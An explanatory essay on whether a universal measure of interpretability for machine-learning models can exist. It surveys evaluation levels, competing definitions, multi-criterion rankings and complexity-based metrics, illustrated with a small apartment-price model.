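# Universal measures of interpretability and the limits of exhaustive evaluation

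## What would a universal measure of interpretability be?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a machine-learning model or its outputs. Such a model is a rule, fitted to past examples, that turns inputs into predictions. Many models are too large for anyone to follow, but people often need to understand them anyway. A bank may have to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, and an engineer has to find the fault behind a bad prediction. Statisticians have interpreted simple linear models since the early nineteenth century. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, date the surge of research under that name to about 2015. The field has since produced many methods but no common unit for measuring how well they work.

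A universal measure of interpretability would be a single score that ranks any models or explanations by how interpretable they are, whatever the user, the task or the type of model. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) call any such measure "ill-defined". They also write that exhaustive evaluation is intractable because of the variety of data and people, combined with the number of possible methods, tasks and settings. They make each claim in one sentence of a short limitations section, without argument. For the second, they cite a book chapter by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who had laid out the problem of evaluation a year earlier in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

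### The vocabulary, on one small model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues fitted a model to apartment sales on the Upper West Side of New York. It predicts a price by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracting $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, it predicts $350,000 + $750,000 − $260,000 = $840,000. The model's features are the number of bathrooms and the floor area.

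This model is inherently interpretable because a reader can see in the formula itself what a second bathroom is worth. Small decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, are also inherently interpretable. But Molnar and colleagues note that a linear model with hundreds of features and complex interaction terms is no longer easy to interpret.

A black box is a model whose workings the user cannot see or cannot follow. Usually the cause is size, as in a neural network with millions of coefficients, but a model can also be a black box because its formula is hidden. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants the apartment formula and gave others the same predictions without it. The function was the same, but only the first group could see how it worked. A score computed from the function alone would be the same for both groups, so a measure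 of interpretability has to account for what the user can see.

When a model is opaque, researchers can produce a post hoc explanation, an account of its behaviour made after training and separate from the model. Feature attribution, a common kind, gives each feature a number for its contribution to an output. For example, the formula prices an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,300 square feet at $1,740,000. Compared with the smaller apartment above, the extra bathroom contributes $350,000 and the extra floor area $550,000. Compared with an imaginary apartment with no bathrooms and no floor area, the contributions are $700,000 and $1,300,000. Both answers are arithmetically correct. The point of comparison, or baseline, is a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher chooses, like the number of features to display.

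Discussions of explanations often refer to faithfulness and simulatability. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. An attribution that gave bathrooms no weight here would be unfaithful, however plausible it looked. Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues scored it as |*m* − *u*|, the gap between the model's prediction *m* and the participant's guess *u* at that prediction. They rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000, so a guess of $900,000 for the 750-square-foot apartment would miss by $100,000. An explanation can have one property and completely lack the other. For example, a printout of every coefficient in a large neural network is perfectly faithful, but nobody could simulate the network from it.

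### Three levels of evaluation, and their price

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations by having the intended users perform the real task. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* gives the example of software that marks fractures in X-rays, which radiologists would test directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such trials to compare the explanations with a demanding baseline, namely how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. This is the most direct test of whether an explanation serves its purpose. It also requires the most resources, including specialists' time, a working system and a careful experimental design, and results from radiologists may not apply to loan officers.

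Human-grounded evaluation replaces the specialists with laypeople and the real task with a simplified one. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to change. In the apartment case, adding a second bathroom would raise the model's price from $840,000 to $1,190,000. The apartment study is an evaluation of this type. For their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250 people through Amazon's crowdworking site at $2.50 each, a total of $3,125. The experiment compared four ways of presenting a price model and included a group with no model. They needed a sample this large to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between two of the presentations on one of the outcomes. The sum is modest for one experiment, but researchers have to pay again for each new task or kind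 of user. They also have to argue that the simplified task keeps whatever mattered in the real one.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy metric, a score that stands in for the quality of an explanation. For a decision tree the proxy might be depth, with shallower trees scoring better. This is easy to compute, but somebody must first show in experiments with people that shallow trees are easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard proxies as most appropriate where such evidence already exists. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) describes the choice among the levels as a trade-off between validity and cost. A universal measure is attractive because it would avoid this trade-off, being as valid as the radiologists' trial and as easy to compute as the depth of a tree.

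### What the measure would have to do

Machine learning already has scores that work roughly like this for accuracy. The apartment that the formula priced at $840,000 sold for $849,000, so the formula was off by $9,000. A neural network's prediction for the same apartment is checked against the same sale price, so the two errors are directly comparable even though the models have nothing in common inside. Interpretability has no equivalent of the sale price because, as Molnar and colleagues point out, nobody knows what the ground-truth explanation looks like.

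Simulatability does have a label, the model's own output, and researchers can build artificial data in which something close to the right explanation is known in advance. But each of these checks tests only one ingredient, and it takes a further argument to show that the ingredient amounts to interpretability. Accuracy is also less universal than it looks. Researchers score price predictions in dollars or explained variance and diagnoses in rates of correct classification, and there is no way to convert one score into the other. A universal measure of interpretability would therefore have to achieve more than accuracy does.

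A universal measure of interpretability would need to give any model or explanation a value that can be compared across different kinds of models and explanations. It would also need construct validity, which means that the score measures interpretability rather than something that tends to accompany it.

Most existing scores cannot assign a value to everything. The apartment formula has no branches, so it has no tree depth. A saliency map, a feature attribution drawn over an image as a heat map, has no branches or coefficients to count.

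Comparability is harder to achieve. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, measured linear models by their number of non-zero coefficients and trees by their number of nodes, and declined to compare interpretability across the two families. The apartment formula scores 2 by these counts and a tree with a single split scores 3, but the counts don't show whether two coefficients are easier to grasp than three nodes. Doshi-Velez and Kim had raised the same problem nine years earlier with models that are sparse in features and models that are sparse in prototypes, meaning typical examples that stand for a group. Three prototype apartments carry far more information than three features. Explanations also differ in scope, since the formula accounts for every prediction the model will make, while an attribution accounts for one.

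These two demands are easy to meet. Counting the characters needed to write each model as a computer program would give every model a number on a single scale. But a terse program in a notation the user has never seen would then score better than a page of plain English, so the score would lack construct validity. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the more general point that any explanation method will rank first if the metric is defined as closeness to that method's own output. This is a practical danger. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, complain that researchers introduced many existing metrics as by-products of their own explanation methods, to make those methods look good.

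### Four claims that sound alike

"There is no universal measure of interpretability" can mean that nobody has agreed on one, that the concept is too unclear to measure, that no measure can exist, or that one exists but nobody can compute it. Writers switch between these meanings, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

Researchers have not agreed on a measure of interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim found little consensus in 2017. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) reports no universal consensus on metrics for models that classify images. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still lists the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internal computations of neural networks, also finds methods with incompatible metrics. This lack of agreement describes the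 current state of the field and would end if researchers converged on a good proposal.

A more basic complaint is that the concept is unclear. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) observed that papers frequently called models interpretable without defining the word, and definitions written since then conflict. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats interpretability as specific to a domain, so a model that counts as interpretable in one field may not in another. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines it primarily by the model's mathematical form, whatever values the coefficients take. By that definition, the apartment formula would be just as interpretable with a coefficient of $35,000 per bathroom, and its subject matter would hardly affect its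 interpretability. These two definitions could rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

Read literally, Dinu and colleagues' term "ill-defined" is a complaint of this sort. They also hold that interpretability can't be measured directly, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly call it a latent property, observable only through what people manage to do. But a latent property can still be estimated. Psychologists regard mathematical ability as latent and estimate it from answers to test questions, and Dinu and colleagues used the same technique to analyse their own experiment.

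The claim that no universal measure can exist is a prediction about every future proposal, so a survey of present disagreement cannot establish it. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) attribute to Murphy (2023) a version of this view, that there is no universal mathematical definition and never will be, because interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reply that a definition can include the user as one of its terms and still be fully general. Much of the disagreement is about what "universal" means. A single formula that takes the user as an input may give the apartment model a high score for an accountant and a low one for a ten-year-old, so it would not provide the one ranking for everybody expected of a universal measure.

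The remaining possibility is a measure that can be defined but not feasibly computed, though a useful estimate may still be possible. One of the conditions in Barbiero and colleagues requires that the user be able to predict the model's output for every possible input. Black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels allow 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, or about 10³⁰. (Barbiero and colleagues say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is too small by about fifty orders of magnitude.) Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Barbiero and colleagues propose to shrink the problem by rewriting the model in terms of a few relevant concepts. A cruder remedy is to test the user on a few hundred random images, as researchers do when they estimate accuracy. This gives a fair estimate of the user's success rate, but no guarantee about any particular image.

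The claim that exhaustive evaluation is intractable concerns the number of experiments required, not the computation needed for a single score. Each combination of method, hyperparameters, model, data, task, metric, user and presentation that a researcher could test is one cell in a design space. If one score ranked explanations correctly for every user and every task, researchers would not need to vary users and tasks, and most of the cells would be redundant. Without such a score, a result for radiologists reading X-rays does not fill in the cells for loan officers, which require separate experiments.

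## Is interpretability one property or several?

A single interpretability score makes sense only if the word "interpretability" refers to a single property. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, by Zachary Lipton, concludes that it covers several distinct ideas. Many papers used the word without defining it, and Lipton considered whether everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down or the term was ill-defined. He thought the literature supported the second explanation, because researchers wanted interpretability for different purposes and used the word for properties that could conflict.

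### What people want it for

Lipton's list of aims includes trust, fairness, discovering causes, coping with conditions that differ from the training data, and giving decision-makers useful information. In each case, the score that engineers train the model to maximise leaves out something that matters to its users. One of Lipton's examples is a model of deaths from pneumonia that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that was keeping those patients alive. A good accuracy score would not have exposed the problem, but a doctor who could see how the model used asthma might have noticed it at once.

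Other users need other things. A rejected loan applicant needs reasons for one decision that are specific enough to contest. A scientist looking for causes needs relationships that hold in the world, so a perfect account of a model that had learned a coincidence would help little. Even trust has more than one meaning. Lipton points out that if it means confidence that the model is accurate, an accuracy score supplies it and interpretability serves no purpose. If it means willingness to hand over control, the user also needs to know which cases the model gets wrong, because a model that fails only where people also fail may be no worse to rely on than a person.

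Doshi-Velez and Kim trace these demands to incompleteness: people ask for explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and use in calculations, as when a tracking system can't locate a missile exactly. They can't do this for a requirement that is missing from the specification. The designers of a clinical system may aim to lower cholesterol and forget to ask whether patients will keep taking the drugs. The designers of a car cannot list every situation in which it might fail, and a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations where errors have no serious consequences, or where people have studied a problem well enough to trust the system. They cite mail sorting and advertising servers among the systems that work without explanations.

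If they are right, what an explanation has to supply depends on what the specification left out, and it is hard to design a score in advance that accounts for this. Even so, understanding might be one capacity with many uses, just as drivers, readers and surgeons need different things from their eyes but opticians can test them all with the same chart.

### Properties that come apart

Lipton's analysis of the properties is harder to answer in this way. Lipton divides transparency, meaning some understanding of how a model works, into three levels. A model is simulatable, in Lipton's strict sense, if a person can work through every step of its calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, coefficient and step has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for instance if they can prove that it will settle on a unique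 solution.

A small linear model like the apartment formula has all three, but it is easy to build models that don't. If someone replaced floor area with an anonymous variable computed from a dozen measurements, a reader given its value could still do the arithmetic but could not say what the coefficient meant. In a linear model with 10,000 plainly named inputs, each coefficient makes sense by itself and the proof about training still holds, but nobody could work through the whole calculation. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are intrinsically more interpretable than neural networks, since a compact network may be easier to follow than a large enough linear model.

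Simulatability can apply to a single prediction or to the whole model. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions on every path may contain 1,023 questions in total, so one prediction is easy to trace but the whole tree is not. Decomposability can mislead. Lipton notes that the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader could find an intuitive explanation for either sign.

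Post hoc explanations fit none of the three levels. People routinely give reasons for their decisions, and others find these reasons useful, although nobody can trace the computations in the speaker's brain. If this makes people interpretable, then interpretability does not require transparency. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* adds further dimensions, such as whether outsiders can query the model, obtain its code or retrain it. These can vary independently of whether anyone can follow the model's computations.

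Even sparsity is hard to compare when one model is sparse in features and another in prototypes. Suppose an alternative to the apartment formula kept three typical apartments and priced each new one like the most similar of them. An experienced broker could recognise each of the three at a glance, while a newcomer would have to study them detail by detail. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experience affects "cognitive chunks", the units in which a person takes in information. The number of features equivalent to one prototype would then depend on the reader, and researchers would have to find it by experiment.

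### From several scores to one ranking

Suppose that researchers could measure two properties perfectly, on scales from 0 to 1, for three explanations of the same model.

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Simplicity | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

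An auditor who cares mainly about faithfulness might give it a weight of 0.7. Explanation A then scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 and beats B. A newcomer who wants a quick overview might reverse the weights, and B would win. The ranking flips when the weight on faithfulness is 4/7, or about 0.57. The right weight depends on what the user needs, so studying the explanations further would not settle it.

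C scores below both A and B on both properties, so it ranks below each of them under any positive weights. In decision theory, A and B are said to dominate C. Scores on several properties therefore give a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. A total order, which ranks every pair, requires more information, which here comes from the purpose.

Dominance can rank fewer pairs of explanations as the number of properties grows. If scores on different properties were unrelated, one explanation would dominate the other in half of randomly chosen pairs with two properties, but in only about one pair in 2,000 with twelve.

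A weighted sum also depends on the scales. At equal weights, B beats A by 0.65 to 0.60. If another researcher measures simplicity on a scale that keeps the three explanations in the same order but gives B 0.5 instead of 0.7, B's total falls to 0.55 and A wins. C still loses to both, because dominance depends only on the order of the scores.

Constraints, like weights, can bring in a purpose. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) proposes that experts in each industry define a set of constraints, and that a model counts as interpretable only if it satisfies all of them. An auditor who required faithfulness of at least 0.8 would accept only A, without assigning any weights. But such a rule does not rank the models that pass, and the people who will use the models still have to decide what it requires.

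### How much priorities vary with the purpose

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people how important twelve criteria for explanations would be in different situations. The first group was 35 researchers and data scientists, most of whom described themselves as very knowledgeable about explainable AI. Each considered one of five systems, which advised on personal investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. They rated the importance of every criterion on a five-point scale for up to six purposes, including improving the model, judging what it can do, and auditing it. The second group, 32 crowd workers with experience of investing, rated the criteria for the investment system only, and for the same purposes except model improvement. They first had to pass at least half of twelve training exercises on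 what the criteria meant.

For auditing, the two groups together gave faithfulness an average of 4.66 and comprehensibility 3.60. For judging the system's capabilities, the order reversed, with faithfulness at 4.10 and comprehensibility at 4.24. One participant explained that leaving out some details might help people who were new to a system. Among the experts, Liao and colleagues report that the importance of the criteria varied significantly with the purpose, at *p* = 0.038. (The *F* value printed beside it, 3.351, would imply a far smaller *p* and also appears beside another effect, so it is probably a misprint.)

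The survey found no detectable difference between types of system (*p* = 0.371). This result fits poorly with Rudin's view that interpretability is specific to a domain, and better with the idea that an auditor of loans and an auditor of diagnoses want much the same thing. However, the survey averaged seven experts per system, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

The purpose changes the ranking of criteria, but some priorities were stable. Faithfulness averaged above 4 for every purpose, and novelty was always at or near the bottom. These ratings are opinions about imagined situations, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, and people might behave differently with real explanations.

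Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to set weights and computing a separate total for each purpose. For explanations A and B, the auditing result depends on how the ratings are converted to weights. If comprehensibility stands in for simplicity, the auditing ratings give faithfulness 56.4% of the weight, just below the 57.1% that A needs to win, so B wins even for auditors. But the lowest rating, 1, meant "not important" and arguably should carry no weight. Subtracting 1 from both ratings raises the share of faithfulness to 58.5%, and A wins. For judging capabilities, B wins either way.

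### Will there ever be a universal definition?

According to Barbiero and colleagues, Murphy's textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023) predicts that there will never be a universal mathematical definition of interpretability. This prediction goes further than the reasoning they report for it, which is only that no universal definition exists because interpretability depends on the user and the task.

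The difference matters because dependence on users and tasks rules out a future definition only if a universal definition may not mention users or tasks, a premise Barbiero and colleagues reject. Rudin's argument omits this premise, as does the one attributed to Murphy. Rudin argues that interpretability is domain-specific and "so there cannot be an all-purpose definition". *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) more cautiously calls a general computational benchmark for all methods unlikely, on the grounds that interpretability is subjective and explanations depend on context. It then proposes metrics for narrower use.

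In a 2021 talk, *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, Kim doubts that anyone will find a single best model of explanation "without context", because philosophers of science have tried for decades to find one. In the 1940s Carl Hempel proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws, and others later appealed to statistical relevance, unification or causal mechanisms. None of these proposals won general acceptance. Pragmatic theories, which Bas van Fraassen developed around 1980, instead made the quality of an explanation depend on the context in which someone asks for it. This history is a good reason to be pessimistic about context-free definitions, but it doesn't rule out a single account that includes context as a variable.

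### Contested concepts that people measure anyway

Researchers can disagree about what a word means and still measure the things it covers. Psychologists disagree about what intelligence is, but they measure vocabulary, working memory and the ability to complete patterns. Fairness is at least as contested, but Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that researchers studying fairness and privacy formalised their criteria, and that rigorous research flourished as a result.

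Molnar and colleagues list several aspects of interpretability that can already be quantified, including sparsity, the strength of interactions between features, and how closely an explanation approximates the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a stronger claim about one component, the faithfulness of an explanation to the model. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which concerns the study of a neural network's internal computations, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that faithfulness is therefore well-defined.

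This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that nothing about interpretability can be measured. It gives less support to a universal measure, because intelligence lends itself to a single measure better than fairness does. People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, which gives psychologists some justification for combining the results into one figure. Measures of fairness, however, can conflict. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) mentions independence, separation and sufficiency. For loans, independence means equal approval rates across groups, separation means equal error rates, and sufficiency means that the same score implies the same chance of repayment in every group. A lender can calculate all three, but cannot in general satisfy them all at once if the groups repay at different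 rates.

Interpretability, like fairness, has criteria that can conflict. Liao and colleagues point out that stability can conflict with faithfulness, because when a model treats two similar cases very differently, a faithful explanation has to change as well. A more complete explanation may also be less compact. Other pairs of criteria, such as compactness and comprehensibility, may rise together, so there could be well under twelve separate dimensions.

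To test whether interpretability is one property or several, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a matrix with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. Each entry records how well people did the task with that method. A statistical procedure would then identify the few underlying factors that best account for the entries. If multiplying one number for each task by one number for each method reproduced the whole matrix, and all these numbers were positive, the methods would rank in the same order on every task, which would be strong evidence for a single property. If the order changed from task to task, no single ranking could be right for all of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected the matrix to be expensive, since each entry requires an evaluation in a real application.

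### Ill-defined or multidimensional?

Measurement theory helps researchers tell a concept with many dimensions from one that is merely unclear. It separates a construct, which is what someone wants to measure, from the metric that stands for it. Liao and colleagues make this distinction between comprehensibility and the speed and correctness of people's answers. Researchers test construct validity, the fit between construct and metric, in several ways. If the metric were the depth of a decision tree, they would ask whether it covers the whole construct, and depth clearly does not measure whether the questions in the tree mean anything to the reader. They would check whether depth agrees with other measures of the same construct and whether it instead tracks something else, such as the difficulty of the data. They would also test whether it predicts what someone who understood the tree should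 be able to do.

Evaluators must define the construct before they can apply any of these checks. The question "How accurately can a loan officer predict the model's decisions after ten minutes with the explanation?" is specific enough for all of them. "How interpretable is the model?" is not, because each of Lipton's kinds of transparency would imply a different list of things to cover. Dinu and colleagues' term "ill-defined" therefore fits the unqualified word "interpretability" but not its components, although researchers name those components inconsistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of the properties that researchers have defined, finds the same term used for different quantities and different terms used for the same quantity. Standard definitions could fix this labelling problem.

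Psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, distinguishes constructs that cause the measured values from constructs composed of them. Temperature causes the readings on a mercury thermometer and an electronic one, so the readings should agree, and a gap between them is an error. Socioeconomic status is composed of income, education and occupation, so a professor's low income doesn't indicate a measurement error, and the researcher has to decide how much each component counts. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call interpretability a latent property, they treat it like temperature. The linear model with 10,000 readable coefficients suggests that it is more like socioeconomic status. If so, two metrics could disagree without either being faulty, and researchers would still have to choose weights even with better instruments.

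The philosopher Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020), as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, objects that defining "interpretable" as "understandable" achieves little while "understandable" remains undefined. Krishnan also denies that interpretability should be a requirement for AI systems. The objection about definitions applies to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who define interpretability as the ability to explain or present in understandable terms to a human. It has less force against definitions based on performance instead of understanding. For example, *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) cites a definition of comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people from a stated population can apply a rule to new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again.

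Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, treat clarifying interpretability as a task for philosophy and ask what exactly people need to understand about a model. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes types of interpretability by which part of machine learning is explained and which part explains it. One person might use the number of bathrooms to explain a predicted price, while another uses past sales to explain why the formula values a bathroom at $350,000. Both requests are clear, but the two answers can't be ranked on one scale until someone specifies what an explanation has to achieve. We can then measure whether each answer achieves it.

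Leblanc would go further and call interpretability an opinion, because it depends on how a particular judge understands a model and on what that judge prefers. Preferences may well be opinions, but understanding isn't subjective just because it depends on the person. Whether a page of Portuguese is readable also depends on the reader, yet a short test will show whether a given reader can read it. If two loan officers understand the same model differently, asking each to predict its next twenty decisions is a fair way to start finding out who understands it better.

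## Can one formula cover every model and every user?

Twenty test questions can show which of two loan officers understands a particular model better. Researchers seeking a general definition of interpretability want a formula that works for any model and takes the user, such as a loan officer, as an input.

### The case for a general definition

In *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that interpretability research is ill-posed without an agreed definition that engineers can act on. Many writers call a model interpretable if its user can predict its results, but this gives no rule for building one. In their later paper on symmetries, Barbiero and colleagues add that the field has instead accumulated long lists of desirable properties, such as modularity, simplicity and stability, which they hope to derive from a few formal principles.

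*Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (Lalor and Guo, 2022) makes a more practical case for measuring how hard an algorithm is for people to understand. In the 1960s, computer scientists worked out how to measure the difficulty of running an algorithm on a computer, which gave later researchers a basis for improving programs. Lalor and Guo want an equivalent measure for human understanding. European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions but doesn't specify how much detail is enough. With such a measure, a regulator could set a limit on how hard loan algorithms are for people with a high-school education to understand.

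The comparison with computing also suggests a reply to the objection that interpretability depends on the user. Sorting a million names takes longer than sorting ten, so computer scientists make the size of the input a variable in the formula for running time. A formula for interpretability could include the user as a variable too, although describing a user is much harder than counting names.

### Counting the parts

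The simplest formulas measure a model's size. In a January 2026 benchmark of 16 methods on 216 datasets, Billa et al. counted tree nodes and non-zero coefficients, treating any coefficient smaller than 0.000001 in absolute value as zero. Lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes coefficients towards zero, kept fewer terms than ordinary linear regression. A method that searches for optimal sparse trees produced smaller trees than the standard method and predicted almost as well, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

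These counts are easy to compute and repeatable. If two trees use the same meaningful features and predict equally well, it is reasonable to prefer the smaller one. But a count can mislead even within one family of models. In a polynomial regression, the number of bathrooms multiplied by floor area counts as one term, just like floor area alone. Billa et al. acknowledge that such terms make a model harder to interpret, however many there are.

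Their classification of the methods helps explain why they compared the counts only within a family. They list linear models as decomposable, trees as simulatable and nearest-neighbour models as algorithmically transparent, which are Lipton's three levels of transparency. The number of coefficients in a linear model therefore stands in for a different property than the number of nodes in a tree.

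Researchers also measure the size of explanations. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* counts the features that receive a non-zero attribution, then refines this count into effective complexity, which ignores features that hardly matter. Effective complexity is the smallest number *k* for which the expected error stays below a tolerance *ε* when the *k* most important features are fixed and the rest vary.

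The formula gives a price of $1,740,000 for the apartment with two bathrooms and 1,300 square feet. Floor area has the larger attribution, so we fix it and let the number of bathrooms vary. The prediction changes by $350,000 with one or three bathrooms and stays the same with two. If all three numbers are equally common, the average change is about $233,000. The effective complexity is therefore 1 with a tolerance of $250,000, but 2 with a tolerance of $100,000. The right tolerance depends on what someone wants to do with the price.

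The count also depends on the units of the explanation. An explanation of an image may assign importance to single pixels or whole patches, or show similar images as examples. Ten pixels, ten patches and ten examples take very different amounts of effort to understand. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* therefore proposes separate metrics for attributions and examples.

### Counting what the reader must keep in mind

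Lalor and Guo make the count depend on the reader. A 1966 theorem shows that programmers can build any algorithm from steps in sequence, choices between branches, and loops, so Lalor and Guo can draw every algorithm as the same kind of diagram. They then simplify the diagram for a particular group of users, following cognitive load theory, a theory of how people learn. According to this theory, working memory holds only a few items at once, but a familiar procedure, called a schema, counts as one item however many steps it contains. If users already know how to take an average, the diagram shows averaging as one operation. Otherwise, it shows an addition followed by a division.

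The cognitive complexity of algorithm *a* for user group *u* is

CC(*a*, *u*) = Σ e^(*C*(*n*) + *P*(*n*) + 1),

where the sum runs over every operation *n* in the simplified diagram. *C*(*n*) counts the conditions that the reader has to remember during the operation, *P*(*n*) counts the operations that feed directly into it, and the 1 stands for the operation itself. A higher score means that the algorithm is harder to understand.

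In Lalor and Guo's example, a program computes total revenue from a list of prices and quantities. Users who know only basic arithmetic see a multiplication with a load of 1 and an addition with a load of 2, so the score is e + e², or about 10.1. Users who know the dot product, which multiplies matching entries in two lists and adds the results, see a single operation, so the score is e, or about 2.7. If the program includes only items priced above $10, every operation gains a condition, and the scores rise to about 27.5 and 7.4.

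Lalor and Guo also scored two methods of recommending films. The first, an additive model, starts from the average rating and adjusts it for the film and the viewer. It scores 172 both for users with less mathematical knowledge and for users with more. The second, a nearest-neighbour model, looks for viewers with similar tastes, and scores 360 for the less mathematical group and 259 for the other. The formula thus puts two different kinds of model on the same scale, which Billa et al. considered impossible to do objectively.

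Lalor and Guo call their framework universal because it applies to any pair of algorithm and user group, but it can rank algorithms differently for different groups. For example, a program that adds up the units sold of all items priced above $10 has one operation and one condition, so it scores e², about 7.4, both for users who know only arithmetic and for users who know the dot product. Total revenue scores 10.1 for the first group and 2.7 for the second, so the units program is easier than total revenue for the first group but harder for the second.

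Lalor and Guo also chose the exponential function, because mental load grows faster than the number of interacting items, but they accept that other nonlinear functions would work. Some rankings depend on which function we pick. A single operation with a load of 4 scores e⁴, about 54.6, while three separate operations, each with a load of 3, score about 60.3 in total. If we replace e with 4, the scores become 256 and 192, so the single operation now scores higher. In the film example, however, the nearest-neighbour method would score higher under any positive function that increases with load.

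Someone also has to decide which schemas a group has. Lalor and Guo took their schemas from the syllabuses of an American high-school equivalency exam and a mathematics test for graduate admissions. Those syllabuses are a sensible way to estimate who knows the dot product, but they wouldn't cover what a broker knows about apartments.

The formula also ignores the length of a list. Lalor and Guo reason that a thousand extra repetitions make more work for a computer but don't make the procedure harder to understand. A linear model performs the same calculation as the revenue example, with coefficients in place of prices and feature values in place of quantities. It therefore gets the same score with 10,000 features as with two, even though it has 5,000 times as many coefficients. The cognitive score suits a reader who wants to know what kind of calculation the model performs, but the coefficient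 count is more useful to someone who has to work out a prediction by hand.

Lalor and Guo present the score as a cheaper complement to user studies. Their evidence is that the score agrees with the common view about which of two film recommenders is easier to understand. A better test would be to teach people both algorithms and see which they learn faster.

### The shortest program

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures complexity without describing a user at all. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function *g*, written *K*(*g*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *g* on a chosen universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. Rao counts a function as interpretable at threshold *k* if *K*(*g*) is at most *k*. An explanation of a model *f* is then an interpretable function that approximates *f*, and the explanation error function gives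 the smallest error that any explanation of the permitted length can achieve:

*ε_f*(*k*) = inf { *E*(*f*, *g*) : *K*(*g*) ≤ *k* }.

Here *E* is either the average or the largest gap between the outputs of *f* and *g*, and "inf" means the lowest value that the explanations can reach or approach. Leaving bathrooms out of the apartment formula would make it shorter but its predictions worse. The function describes this trade-off for every length. A demand for a simple explanation is therefore incomplete until someone says how much error is acceptable.

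Rao's complexity gap theorem holds that any explanation sufficiently simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. To prove this, suppose that an explanation *g* is simpler than the model *f* but gives the same output for every input. Then *f* and *g* are the same function, so the shortest program for *g* also computes *f*. *K*(*f*) is therefore no larger than *K*(*g*), which contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler. Rao requires *g* to be simpler by more than a fixed constant, but on a single machine the proof works without this condition.

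The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which could be on one image out of 10³⁰. It also concerns the complexity of the function, which may be low even when the model that computes it is large. If a neural network with a million coefficients had learned the apartment formula exactly, the function's Kolmogorov complexity would be low and the formula would explain the network perfectly. The theorem therefore doesn't show that large networks need long explanations.

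Rao goes further and claims that for nearly all random functions with yes-or-no outputs, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This cannot be right, because an explanation could list the correct outputs for three-quarters of a large table and answer "no" everywhere else. It would be about a quarter shorter than the full table, but wrong on only about half of the remaining quarter, or an eighth of all inputs.

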